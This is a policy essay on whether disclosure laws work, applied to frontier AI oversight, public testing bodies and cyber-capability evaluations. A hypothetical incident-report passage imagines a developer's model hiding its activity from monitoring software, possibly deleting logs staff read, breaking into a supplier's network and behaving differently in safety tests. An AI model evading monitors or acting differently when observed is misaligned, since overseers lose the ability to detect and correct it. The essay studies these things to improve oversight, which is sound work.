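The report cards helped match patients with suitable hospitals. But surgeons and hospitals also selected their patients, and overall the cards led to more expensive care and worse health, particularly among sicker patients. These results cover only the short run, and better adjustment for patients' illnesses might later have reduced the incentive to refuse sicker patients. Surgeons' choices of patients are also hard to separate from patients' choices of surgeon, since both change when the scores become public.

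### Water companies and mines

In 1993 a parasite in Milwaukee's drinking water made 400,000 people ill and killed more than 50, according to the Transparency Policy Project. Congress responded in 1996 by requiring water utilities to give their customers an annual report on contamination and on any breaches of federal standards. Utilities with at least 10,000 customers had to mail the report, those with 501 to 9,999 could publish it in a local newspaper, and smaller ones only had to supply it on request.

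These size limits let economists compare utilities that faced different duties. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, studied 517 systems in Massachusetts and found that those required to mail reports cut violations by 30–44%. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, studied nearly 47,000 systems nationwide. They paired utilities that had to publish a report with similar ones below the size limit, and compared how violations changed after 1998. Publication reduced breaches of health standards by about a third, or roughly four a year for every 100 utilities, and the effect lasted for the four years they studied. The evidence was mixed on whether mailing the report made a further difference.

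Baker and colleagues think the improvement most likely happened because the annual disclosure duty led utilities to learn from their violations and improve their processes. If so, disclosure built technical capacity, but in the organisations that had to disclose. Pressure from customers probably did not cause the improvement, because a household cannot usually switch to another water company and the effect did not consistently vary with local income, race, education or voting.

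The national result has two weaknesses. It disappears in one version of the analysis that leaves out utilities with more than 10,000 customers, so the larger utilities may account for much of it. Some utilities may also have timed or chosen their water samples to avoid finding a violation, a practice documented in earlier research. Baker and colleagues did rule out one kind of cheating, which is to kill more microbes by adding extra disinfectant that can leave harmful chemicals in the water. Violations of the limits on those chemicals did not rise.

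Mining provides a cleaner test of whether publicity matters when the information is not new. The Dodd-Frank Act, a US financial reform law of 2010, requires mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their safety records in their financial reports, although these records were already public elsewhere. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016) compared the mines of registered companies with those of other owners, before and after the change. Citations for breaking safety rules fell by about 11% per hour of inspection and injuries by 13%, according to Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*. Miners also produced less per hour.

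Share prices moved when companies disclosed citations, and Christensen and colleagues concluded that the financial reports seemed to make investors more aware of safety. But a few months before the law passed, an explosion killed 29 people at Upper Big Branch, a West Virginia coal mine owned by a company listed on the stock exchange. Other listed companies may have improved their safety because of the disaster rather than the disclosure requirement.

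Utilities had reported violations to regulators for years before they had to tell their customers, and the mine records were already public. The gains in both fields therefore came from utilities and mining companies improving their conduct, the mining companies possibly under pressure from investors. These gains are not evidence that disclosure helps officials discover problems.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

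Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers who use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have the tool independently audited every year. They must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that they use the tool. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different races and sexes. For example, if the tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, women have an "impact ratio" of 0.7 (35 divided by 50). Lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but the law sets no minimum.

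In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) report that 155 students searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers. Only 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 a notice. The others had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool decides alone, counts for more than any other factor or overrules other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools meet these criteria, and outsiders cannot check. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance".

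Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have kept them private, since a bad ratio could invite a discrimination claim under federal law. Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers cannot tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to detect. By November 2024, a later and wider search by Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had found only 44 reports, which covered about 2% of the 500 largest American companies.

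Some employers responded by avoiding the tools, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), even though the city had not taken action against anyone. Avoiding the tools might protect applicants from a biased one, but it leaves them with human recruiters, who don't have to be audited for bias.

The city learned little even from the documents that employers did publish. Its consumer protection department reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem. The State Comptroller's auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 possible problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and three quarters of the calls never reached the department.

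Developers have less room to decide that SB 53 does not apply to them, because computing power and revenue are easier to define than how much a recruiter relied on a score. But SB 53 also has no public list of covered companies, so a missing document can be just as hard to interpret.

### What regulators and researchers have learned

The US Toxics Release Inventory is one of the two disclosure schemes that best test whether published information teaches outsiders something useful. Congress created it in 1986 after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. It requires factories to report every year how much of each listed chemical they release. The first figures came out in 1989, and reported releases fell by nearly half over the following decade.

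Part of that fall probably came from pressure on companies. James Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the first figures appeared. Officials also used the figures. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency chose 17 of the listed chemicals and asked companies to halve releases of them by 1995. Companies reported meeting the target early, but those that volunteered may have been planning cuts anyway.

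The inventory began everywhere at once, so there is no group of similar factories without it for comparison. The companies also estimated many of the figures themselves. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton (2006) compared reported releases with readings from government air monitors. Some large drops that companies reported did not appear in the monitor readings. Researchers could discover this only because the factories reported amounts of named chemicals that the government was measuring independently.

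The other scheme is the registration of clinical trials. A drug's maker can test it against many measures of health and publish only the ones that improved, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. Registration makes this harder by recording what a trial will measure before the results are known. The United States opened a public registry in 2000, and a 2007 law added a requirement to post the results of many trials there.

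*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main measure, compared with only two of the 25 published later, when researchers had to declare that measure in advance. This suggests that many of the earlier successes came from choosing the measure afterwards. But the paper only compares two periods, and ordinary care had also improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to do better.

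Trial registration also shows that compliance can be low when enforcement is weak. Nicholas DeVito and colleagues (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, found that researchers had reported the results of only 41% of trials by the legal deadline, a year after completion. The register at least showed which trials were missing results, whereas nobody can list the employers who should have published a hiring audit.

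A regulator can also have accurate information that the public lacks. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Erick Turner and colleagues, 2008) compared medical journals with the files of the Food and Drug Administration, which approves drugs in the United States. In the journals, 94% of the trials appeared positive, compared with 51% in the agency's own analysis. The agency's reviewers had the full record when they decided whether to approve a drug, but doctors who relied on the journals did not have it.

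These are good examples of outsiders learning from disclosure, but neither shows that what they learned led to a measured fall in harm. That would be hard to show for any law, because an official may use a fact years later in a rule that applies to every company, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison. This difficulty is part of the reason the evidence is weakest for the benefit that the capacity argument promises.

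| Rule | Did users choose differently? | Did disclosers change their conduct? | Did regulators or researchers learn something useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant grades | Yes | Scores rose; effect on illness doubtful | Not measured |
| Surgeons' report cards | Patients and hospitals matched better | Yes, including by avoiding sicker patients | Not measured |
| Drinking-water reports | Probably not | Yes; about a third fewer violations | Regulators already had the records |
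| Mine-safety records | Investors reacted | Yes; fewer citations and injuries | The records were already public |
| Hiring audits | Not measured | Some employers avoided the tools | Very little |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Investors reacted | Reported releases fell; some falls doubtful | Yes; effect on harm unclear |
| Trial registration | Not measured | Researchers declared their measures in advance | Yes; effect on patients not measured |

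### When disclosure works, and the case against it

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil argue in *Full Disclosure* (2007) that disclosure works when people receive the information as they make a decision, in a form they can easily use, and when the discloser notices their response and has a reason to care. A letter grade in a restaurant window meets all of these conditions. However, Ho and colleagues point out that Fung, Graham and Weil made restaurant grading their model based only on the evidence from Los Angeles.

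Their theory also led them to expect that drinking-water reports would lose their effect over time, because utilities gained little from good results and no organised citizen groups pressed for improvement. Baker and colleagues found no such decline. A theory based on how users respond may leave out what organisations learn from having to examine their own performance.

*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), by the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, argues that disclosure laws usually fail. For a law to work, legislators must pick the right information, companies must present it clearly, and people must read it, understand it and use it well. Most people lack the time and expertise to do this, and each new notice competes with all the others for their attention. Legislators still like disclosure because it costs the government little and offends few people, so it can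 take the place of a rule that would work better.

Their criticism applies mainly to documents that help ordinary people make complicated choices, such as the terms of a loan. It fits the hiring notices well, since few applicants can turn down a job because of an audit's impact ratio. It is less convincing against water reports, which worked even though customers probably did little with them. It also carries little weight against information meant for researchers, who have the time and training to read it. Whoever the readers are, there is still a danger that disclosure will replace stronger rules.

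### A frontier developer's transparency report

Suppose Arden, the imaginary frontier developer, publicly reports that its new model poses an acceptable risk of helping someone make a biological weapon. Few customers would stop using the model. A diner who avoids a dirty restaurant protects himself, but a company that stops using Arden's model bears the whole cost of switching, while the benefit is spread across everyone who might be attacked. On Fung, Graham and Weil's conditions, disclosure is unlikely to work well here through customers' choices.

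Investors might respond to Arden's report, as they did to disclosures about mine safety and toxic chemicals, because a disaster could cost Arden a great deal in lawsuits. But investors can compare mines using citations issued by government inspectors, whereas Arden judges its own tests, and a rival may have used different ones.

Writing the report could still improve Arden's conduct, as it probably did at the water utilities. Managers who have to sign a statement about biological weapons may ask for a test that their staff would otherwise have skipped. But the utilities had to count breaches of limits set by the government, while Arden sets its own limits. Arden could also avoid difficult cases, as the surgeons did, for instance by not running a test that the model might fail, or by keeping a risky model for internal use, which requires no transparency report.

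Researchers have the most to gain from disclosure, but a summary of Arden's conclusions gives them little to analyse. The toxics inventory became useful because thousands of factories reported the same chemicals in the same units year after year. The closest equivalent for AI would be a few tests that every large developer had to run and report in the same way, with an outside laboratory repeating some of them. Developers would be tempted to train their models for those tests, so somebody would need to keep some of the questions secret and replace them regularly.

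A less burdensome change could be based on trial registration. Before testing the model, Arden could file a short statement of which tests it would run, which version of the model it would use and what score would lead it to add safeguards. It would then have to report every result. The statement could stay confidential until release if it contained anything dangerous. Readers could see whether Arden had dropped a test or moved its threshold after learning the score.

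## Public bodies that test AI systems and read the disclosures

Anyone who notices that Arden has dropped a test must also know whether the test mattered. The State Comptroller's auditors found far more possible problems in New York City's hiring audits than the city's own reviewers had, which suggests that what a review finds depends heavily on who does it.

*Absorptive Capacity* (1990), by Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, defines an organisation's absorptive capacity as its ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and use it. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the organisation's people already know, so a company that does its own research also learns more from other people's. A company without that knowledge may not realise what it is missing, and may never invest in catching up. Their evidence came from American manufacturers, but the reasoning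 probably applies to public bodies too. If so, an office that receives disclosures has reason to run some tests of its own, even if the developer has already run similar ones.

### An incident report inside a public office

In June 2028 Arden reports that one of its internal models hid its activity from monitoring software and broke into a supplier's network. Staff first need a secure way to receive the report, because it may describe a weakness that an attacker could still exploit, and a way to confirm that it came from Arden. The law must also require Arden to file the report and must keep it confidential, and California's SB 53 does both. California's portal accepts reports from the public as well as from developers, according to *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), so staff there must also separate genuine warnings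 from mistakes and pranks. Before the portal opened, Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, a guide for company lawyers, could refer them only to contact details on the Cal OES website.

The next step is triage, or deciding how urgent the report is. The officer on duty has to find out whether the model is still running and whether the supplier knows about the break-in. The officer needs enough technical knowledge to recognise a serious incident in a badly written report, and the authority to wake somebody up. SB 53 requires Cal OES to review developers' reports but lets it choose whether to review those from the public. Singer and colleagues count triage among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

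A specialist then reads the report closely. Suppose the report's only description of the model's behavior is that it "avoided monitoring". The model may have used a network connection that the monitoring software did not cover, or it may have deleted logs it knew staff would read. If it used an uncovered connection, the network needs repair. Deleted logs would be more worrying, because a model that knows how staff watch it may also have behaved differently in Arden's safety tests.

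To find out which happened, the office needs the surviving logs, the model's written reasoning and the results of earlier tests, and a way to compel Arden to supply them. SB 53 gives Cal OES no express power to do this, so the office would depend on Arden's cooperation or on the Attorney General, who can issue subpoenas. The EU's AI Office can demand information itself and fine a company that refuses.

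The office may then refer the case to somebody who can act on it, which requires staff who know the other agencies and a law that permits sharing. SB 53 lets Cal OES share the report with other public bodies but does not mention companies such as the supplier, so officials would probably have to rely on Arden or the police to warn the supplier. Finally, whoever writes the anonymous annual summary must know attackers' methods well enough to judge which details would help other developers without teaching criminals anything new.

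No emergency prompts anyone to read a quarterly summary of risks from internal use, and much of its value comes from comparing it with earlier ones. A reader who knows the last three might notice that Arden has stopped mentioning a test, or that a model that used to write code under supervision now runs experiments alone. If that reader leaves, a successor can still read the old summaries but may not know what to look for.

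### Who does this work

The five main bodies differ greatly in size and purpose.

| Body | Staff | Money | Powers | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | Research and testing; cannot compel companies | Voluntary, often before release |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No public figure | About $10 million a year | Testing and voluntary standards; cannot compel companies | Voluntary agreements |
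| EU AI Office | More than 125 in 2025, across all its work | No separate public figure for supervising models | Can demand information, test models, order changes and impose fines | By right, for models on the European market |
| California's Cal OES | Two positions proposed for SB 53 | $618,000 a year proposed | Receives and reviews reports; the Attorney General enforces the law | None under SB 53 |
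| New York's DIGIT | No public figure | No public figure | Registers developers, receives reports and makes rules; the Attorney General seeks the main penalties | Terms for its partner research centre are not public |

Britain's AI Security Institute opened in 2023 and is part of the government's science department. It reports funding of £66 million a year. The £120 million reported in The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* would fund it for nearly two more years at that rate. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call the institute highly effective but think its way of working needs to change. They credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and with building test software that safety organisations elsewhere have adopted. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies.

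Defenders of the UK's AI Security Institute argue that companies will show a researcher things they would hide from a regulator. This is plausible, but Britain has no AI regulator with comparable expertise to compare it with. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow louder.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the American equivalent. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, puts its budget at $10 million a year, less than an eighth of the British figure. CAISI is part of NIST, the measurement agency that tested facial recognition systems. NIST writes voluntary standards, and supporters say this makes businesses willing to work with it. CAISI can also call on other parts of the federal government, including laboratories with classified knowledge of nuclear weapons, so its budget understates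 the expertise available to it.

The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, which reported in 2025 that the office had more than 125 staff. Many of them do work other than oversight, such as promoting AI research and the use of AI by European businesses. Since August 2026 the office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can test a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, and it can order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. The main argument for this arrangement is that a company cannot avoid scrutiny by becoming less cooperative. But the arrangement depends on the office using its powers well, and the office buys some of its technical expertise from outside.

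The smallest documented operation is in California, where most American frontier developers are based. The governor's budget for 2026–27 proposed two positions and $618,000 a year for Cal OES to carry out SB 53, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The office would have 1,914 positions in total. The SB 53 money was for setting up ways to receive incident reports and risk summaries, and the proposal did not mention analysing them. Because SB 53 was amended late, the usual estimate of a bill's costs had left out Cal OES.

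The online explainer *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* says the law "suddenly makes Cal OES an important governing body for frontier AI". Giving Cal OES this role is easier to defend for incidents than for risk summaries. Cal OES coordinates the state's disaster response and oversees its cybersecurity centre, so it already knows whom to call in an emergency. Its record with complicated technology is less reassuring. The committee reports that the office has spent $456.6 million since 2019 on a new emergency-call system that it had expected to finish by 2022. The system is now due in 2030, and earlier updates to legislators omitted or understated serious problems. A different part of the office runs that project, but the delays are a reason to ask who will supervise the office's AI work.

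The workload may soon grow. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the governor asked for ways to extend the reporting duty to more loss-of-control incidents. The resulting recommendations would also let the state order a model shut down immediately in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). An official who can shut down a model needs to understand an incident report within hours, and two people cannot cover every night and weekend.

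New York put its Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department has required financial companies to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours since 2017, so it has experience with the kind of deadline AI developers will face. Large developers must renew their registration every two years and can face a penalty of $1,000 a day for some filing failures, according to the National Law Review. They must also pay assessments towards the office's costs. These fees make DIGIT less dependent on the state budget, although its income then comes from the companies it supervises.

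DIGIT can get technical help from a new research centre at Binghamton University, a public university. The centre will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' frameworks, and it started with $55 million in donations and capital, The Paypers reported. A university can hire researchers more freely than a government department. But the centre has no published annual budget beyond its starting money, and it may come to depend on its donors. The state has also not said what the centre may demand from a developer that declines to provide its model.

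### Access by goodwill, contract and right

Suppose a public body wants to test whether the model that Arden plans to release on 15 March 2028 could break into a company's network without human help. The testers want to start on 16 February, four weeks before release. They need access to the model's written reasoning, a version without the usual safeguards, and permission to publish their conclusions.

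They also need a lot of computing power. In July 2026 the British institute warned that a model may look less dangerous than it is if testers give it too little computing power to work through a problem. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the institute as saying, "The most informative evaluations may be expensive". A tester with a tenth of the budget might honestly report that Arden's model failed, even though a determined attacker would have succeeded with it.

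Under a voluntary arrangement, Arden could provide all of this on 16 February, before any law required it to. The testers could talk informally with Arden's engineers and suggest fixes before the model's public release. But Arden could also give them four days instead of four weeks, or refuse to provide the next model.

Britain's experience shows that a foreign government can also interrupt voluntary access. In September 2026 the institute said that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* also mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's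 Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list them all, and said that countries relying on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

A contract could set the starting date, the model version and the rules for publication, so that neither side could quietly change them midway. The American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 that provided for access before and after release, and the AI Security Institute has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. Such agreements commit a company more clearly than a verbal promise, but many are not enforceable in court, and a company can let one lapse. A government has more bargaining power when it is a customer. If a health ministry wanted to buy Arden's model, it could make the network test a condition of the sale, although Arden might prefer to lose the sale.

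Of these arrangements, only a legal right would let the testers insist on access. The EU's AI Office can require access to a model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can fine a company that refuses. It must give its reasons and allow time for a reply. However, the AI Act applies mainly to models on the European market, so the office probably could not insist on starting in February. In the four weeks before release, the testers would still have to rely more on Arden's goodwill than on the law.

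A British law creating the same right might not have secured access to Mythos 5.1 either. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but if the US government told an American company not to share a model, the company would probably obey and delay its British release.

Testers do not need permission to study models whose weights anyone can download. The British institute found that two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Testing open models therefore gives officials practice and some idea of what attackers will soon have, but it does not show what a developer's newest internal model can do.

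### Whether competent staff get better results

No study has compared AI offices that have good staff with those that have bad staff. The closest evidence comes from government purchasing, where records of thousands of contracts show how well each office did. In *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes*, Francesco Decarolis, Leonardo Giuffrida and colleagues (2020) studied US federal contracts for services and construction. They measured each agency's competence using a survey in which federal employees rated their workplace.

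Competent agencies may get better results simply because they have easier contracts. To address this, Decarolis and colleagues used deaths among certain employees, which lower an agency's competence for reasons unrelated to its contracts. More competent agencies had shorter delays, smaller cost overruns and fewer renegotiations. If every agency had been as competent as NASA, Decarolis and colleagues estimated, the government would have avoided $6.7 billion of cost overruns over the period they studied. Cooperation within an office seemed to explain much of the difference. The evidence is weaker than an experiment's because a death may also disrupt an office in ways unrelated to skill.

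*Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, by Michael Best, Jonas Hjort and David Szakonyi, provides similar evidence from 16 million purchases by Russian public bodies. The officials and organisations in charge accounted for 39% of the variation in prices paid for the same items. How well officials buy goods is easier to judge than how well they read a risk assessment, because prices can be compared. These studies make it likely that staff matter in AI oversight too, but don't show how much.

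Competent staff must also be able to act on what they find. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues returned to Gujarat, where they had tested new rules for pollution auditors. They worked with the state regulator to roughly double inspections at a randomly chosen half of 960 factories. Inspectors found more breaches and sent more warnings, but average pollution hardly fell. The regulator reserved its costly penalties, such as closure, for the most extreme polluters, and the extra inspections found few of those.

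This was partly because the researchers had required the regulator to allocate the extra visits at random. When officials chose which factories to inspect, they visited some less than once a year and those they suspected were the worst polluters up to ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimated that these chosen inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. Even so, officials often knew little about how much a factory polluted, and better measurements would have helped them choose.

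If this applies to AI, requiring more reports will achieve little when an office cannot tell which ones matter or act on them. Cal OES would learn more from asking detailed questions about one worrying model than from briefly reviewing every quarterly summary. But the Indian officials could learn from years of visits to hundreds of factories, whereas an AI office deals with only a few developers, whose technology changes between reports.

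### Pay, careers and independence

The British institute pays less than private companies, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note, but it still attracts strong technical staff. Some accept the lower pay for the chance to influence government or to study models from several developers. An experiment in Mexico suggests that governments could pay more without attracting people who care only about money. Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, studied a recruitment drive that randomly assigned different salaries to different places. Higher pay attracted more able applicants, and they were no less motivated to serve the public. But a modest rise would not match an AI company's offer.

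People move between AI companies, government and the organisations that donors fund. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser, previously led the governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining the institute, and has since left for the donor-funded Resolution. Three contributors to the Carnegie report by Singer and colleagues went to AI companies or Cal OES, and two others have joined Coefficient Giving.

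The case for these moves is that hardly anyone else knows how frontier developers work. Expertise can also outlast the agency that built it, as with Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who advised the federal AI Safety Institute and was one of four experts who advised California on its latest recommendations. The danger is that an official who hopes to work for a company will go easy on it.

There is evidence that the prospect of a job in industry can make officials either more lenient or stricter. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners approved more applications from firms that later hired them, and that these patents were less influential. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues studied lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, a US financial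 regulator. Those who later joined law firms that defend companies had generally pursued cases more aggressively, perhaps to show off their skill, though some results for lawyers in Washington were less reassuring.

An AI evaluator's position looks more like the patent examiner's. The lawyers moved to firms with many clients, while an evaluator has only a few possible employers and may be testing one of them. A rule that made staff wait a year before joining a company they had tested would reduce the temptation to favor a future employer, but it would also deter some of the people governments most need to recruit.

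Donors can also influence government through staff. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was helping to pay for fellows working on AI policy in congressional offices. Critics feared that the fellows would direct attention towards catastrophic risks and away from present harms. Supporters could answer that scientific societies have placed fellows in Congress since the 1970s, and that legislators had few other technical advisers. The arrangement would be safer with several independent donors, but in AI safety one donor is far larger than the rest.

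Governments depend on developers for resources as well as access. OpenAI helped pay for the British institute's Alignment Project. OpenAI and Anthropic are also offering Britain's new biosecurity programme up to £200 million in model credits and access, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes*. TechUK, which represents technology companies, had asked for more funding for the institute. Companies may want a strong tester because its approval reassures customers, or because they would prefer it to a regulator. No public evidence shows that the institute has softened a finding to please a developer, but the public could hardly tell if it had, because the companies' agreements with it are voluntary and much of its work is confidential.

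### New names and new mandates

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute within NIST in 2023. The institute was based on executive decisions rather than a law, which made it quick to set up and easy to change. Donald Trump cancelled Biden's main AI executive order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the institute's director left the following month. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, saying that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

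The new mandate kept voluntary agreements with companies and tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It added assessing foreign AI systems and defending American companies against burdensome foreign rules, and it dropped work on fairness and the wider social effects of AI. The administration argued that the centre should focus on demonstrable security risks and help American companies compete. An elected government is entitled to set those priorities, and a security mandate may win support from politicians who distrust the word "safety".

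Britain had made a similar change in February 2025, when its AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The government announced a new team on criminal misuse and closer work with the national security services, according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*. The announcement also quoted Amodei on how Anthropic's model might improve British public services. Unlike the American institute, the British one kept its generous funding, so it could keep testing on a large scale.

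Even when an agency keeps its staff, a change of political direction can make them less effective. *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu, 2023) found that American civil servants did not generally leave when the other party won the presidency. But cost overruns were about 8% higher than average on contracts run by officials whose party had lost, apparently because those officials' morale suffered. In a small AI team, a few resignations could do more damage than low morale, since each specialist may be the only person who understands a particular test.

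California's and New York's offices are better protected from a change of leader because state legislatures set their duties by law. A new governor could not cancel SB 53 with an executive order, but could leave the two positions at Cal OES vacant. Developers would still send risk summaries, but the office would have nobody trained to read them.

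## How research and disclosure lead to working defences

After a trained reader spots a danger in a developer's report, somebody still has to turn that finding into a defence before anyone is protected. A defence is anything that reduces the harm a dangerous AI capability can do, such as a safeguard inside a model, a limit on who can use the model, a repaired computer system, or a service that screens for attacks or warns of them.

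In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) distinguish controls on AI itself from "adaptation", which means preparing society for AI that people can already use. Suppose a criminal uses a chatbot to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving away passwords. The developer can train the chatbot to refuse, and the company can adapt by hiding its staff's contact details, teaching them to recognise such emails and limiting what one stolen password gives access to. Bernardi and colleagues expect adaptation to matter more over time, because AI is getting cheaper to build and governments cannot supervise every small developer.

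They describe adaptation as a cycle of assessing a risk, choosing a response, then carrying it out and measuring the result. Dividing the cycle into six smaller steps makes it easier to see where the work stops. People have to detect the risk, measure it, tell those who can act, design a remedy, get organisations to adopt it, and check that it works. In the email example, a bank notices the messages, researchers measure how many employees they fool, and other banks hear about it. An engineer then builds a filter, the banks install it, and a later test shows whether fewer employees give away their passwords.

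### Finding software flaws faster than people can fix them

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested AI models' hacking skills since 2023. Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it solved 73% of expert-level tasks. No model had been able to complete any of those tasks before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to conquer, or about 20 hours for a human expert. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of its ten attempts. A later version did so in six of ten and also beat a second simulation that no model had solved, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

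The simulated networks had no staff defending them, and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. The results therefore show that Mythos Preview could attack a small, poorly protected network once it had access, but not whether it could attack a well-defended one. AISI is building tests with active defences. It also needs longer tests, because the longest task in its standard set takes an expert 12 hours and the newest models solve nearly all of the long tasks.

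Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that no developer, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. The company instead gave about 50 partners access so that they could repair their own software before attackers had a similar tool. By late May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

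Anthropic also used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. Most of the flaws it found had not been fixed, or even reported, by 22 May.

| Stage | Serious flaws in open-source software |
|---|---|
| Estimated by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by security specialists | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Known to have a patch | 75 |

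Anthropic reported some of the 530 without a full check because the maintainers asked for them. It said it had counted few patches because many reports were recent, it had probably missed some repairs, and maintainers were already overloaded. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

More time has helped only a little. Maintainers had patched 97 (6%) of the 1,596 flaws of all severities that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, according to figures that Openwall (2026) copied from the company's public dashboard. Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 repairs and 2,096 reported flaws without a confirmed repair, or about 9% repaired. VulnCheck prefers a figure of 0.8%, but that is harsh because it counts every finding, including thousands that nobody has verified.

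Organisations that own the affected code have fixed flaws much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, and businesses using a weaker, commercially available Anthropic model patched more than 2,100 in three weeks. Anthropic says this is largely because companies can fix their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. Detection and measurement worked well in this case, but adoption of the open-source fixes stalled.

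A restricted release gives defenders only a little time to make repairs. AISI found that downloadable models lagged earlier closed models by four to seven months. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview's hacking ability, the restriction would have given defenders until sometime between August and November 2026.

Some people doubt that the restriction was necessary. They argue, as Epoch AI reports, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, yet its launch led to no catastrophe. AISI's results partly support them, since GPT-5.5 also took over the simulated company network in three of ten attempts. This evidence weakens any claim that a general release would have caused immediate disaster. It is weaker evidence about slower harm, because a victim may not discover a break-in for months or may not know that the attacker used AI.

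### Warning the people who can fix a flaw

Details of an unrepaired flaw help attackers as well as the people trying to fix it. Knowledge that can do harm when it spreads is often called an information hazard. Software security has long handled this hazard through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder tells the software's maintainer privately and publishes the details 90 days after discovering the flaw. If a patch is ready sooner, the finder publishes about 45 days after its release, which gives users time to install it. Details of a flaw found on 1 June would be published on 30 August, or around 5 August if the maintainer released a patch on 21 June.

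The deadline gives the maintainer a reason to act, and eventual publication lets everyone else learn from the mistake. Before publication, outsiders cannot check the finder's claims. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking readers to trust it instead of releasing details. Anthropic can partly answer this objection because six independent security firms assessed most of the 1,752 flaws that people checked, and 91% of those flaws proved real. But Anthropic works with these firms, so a sceptic would still want somebody else to choose the checkers.

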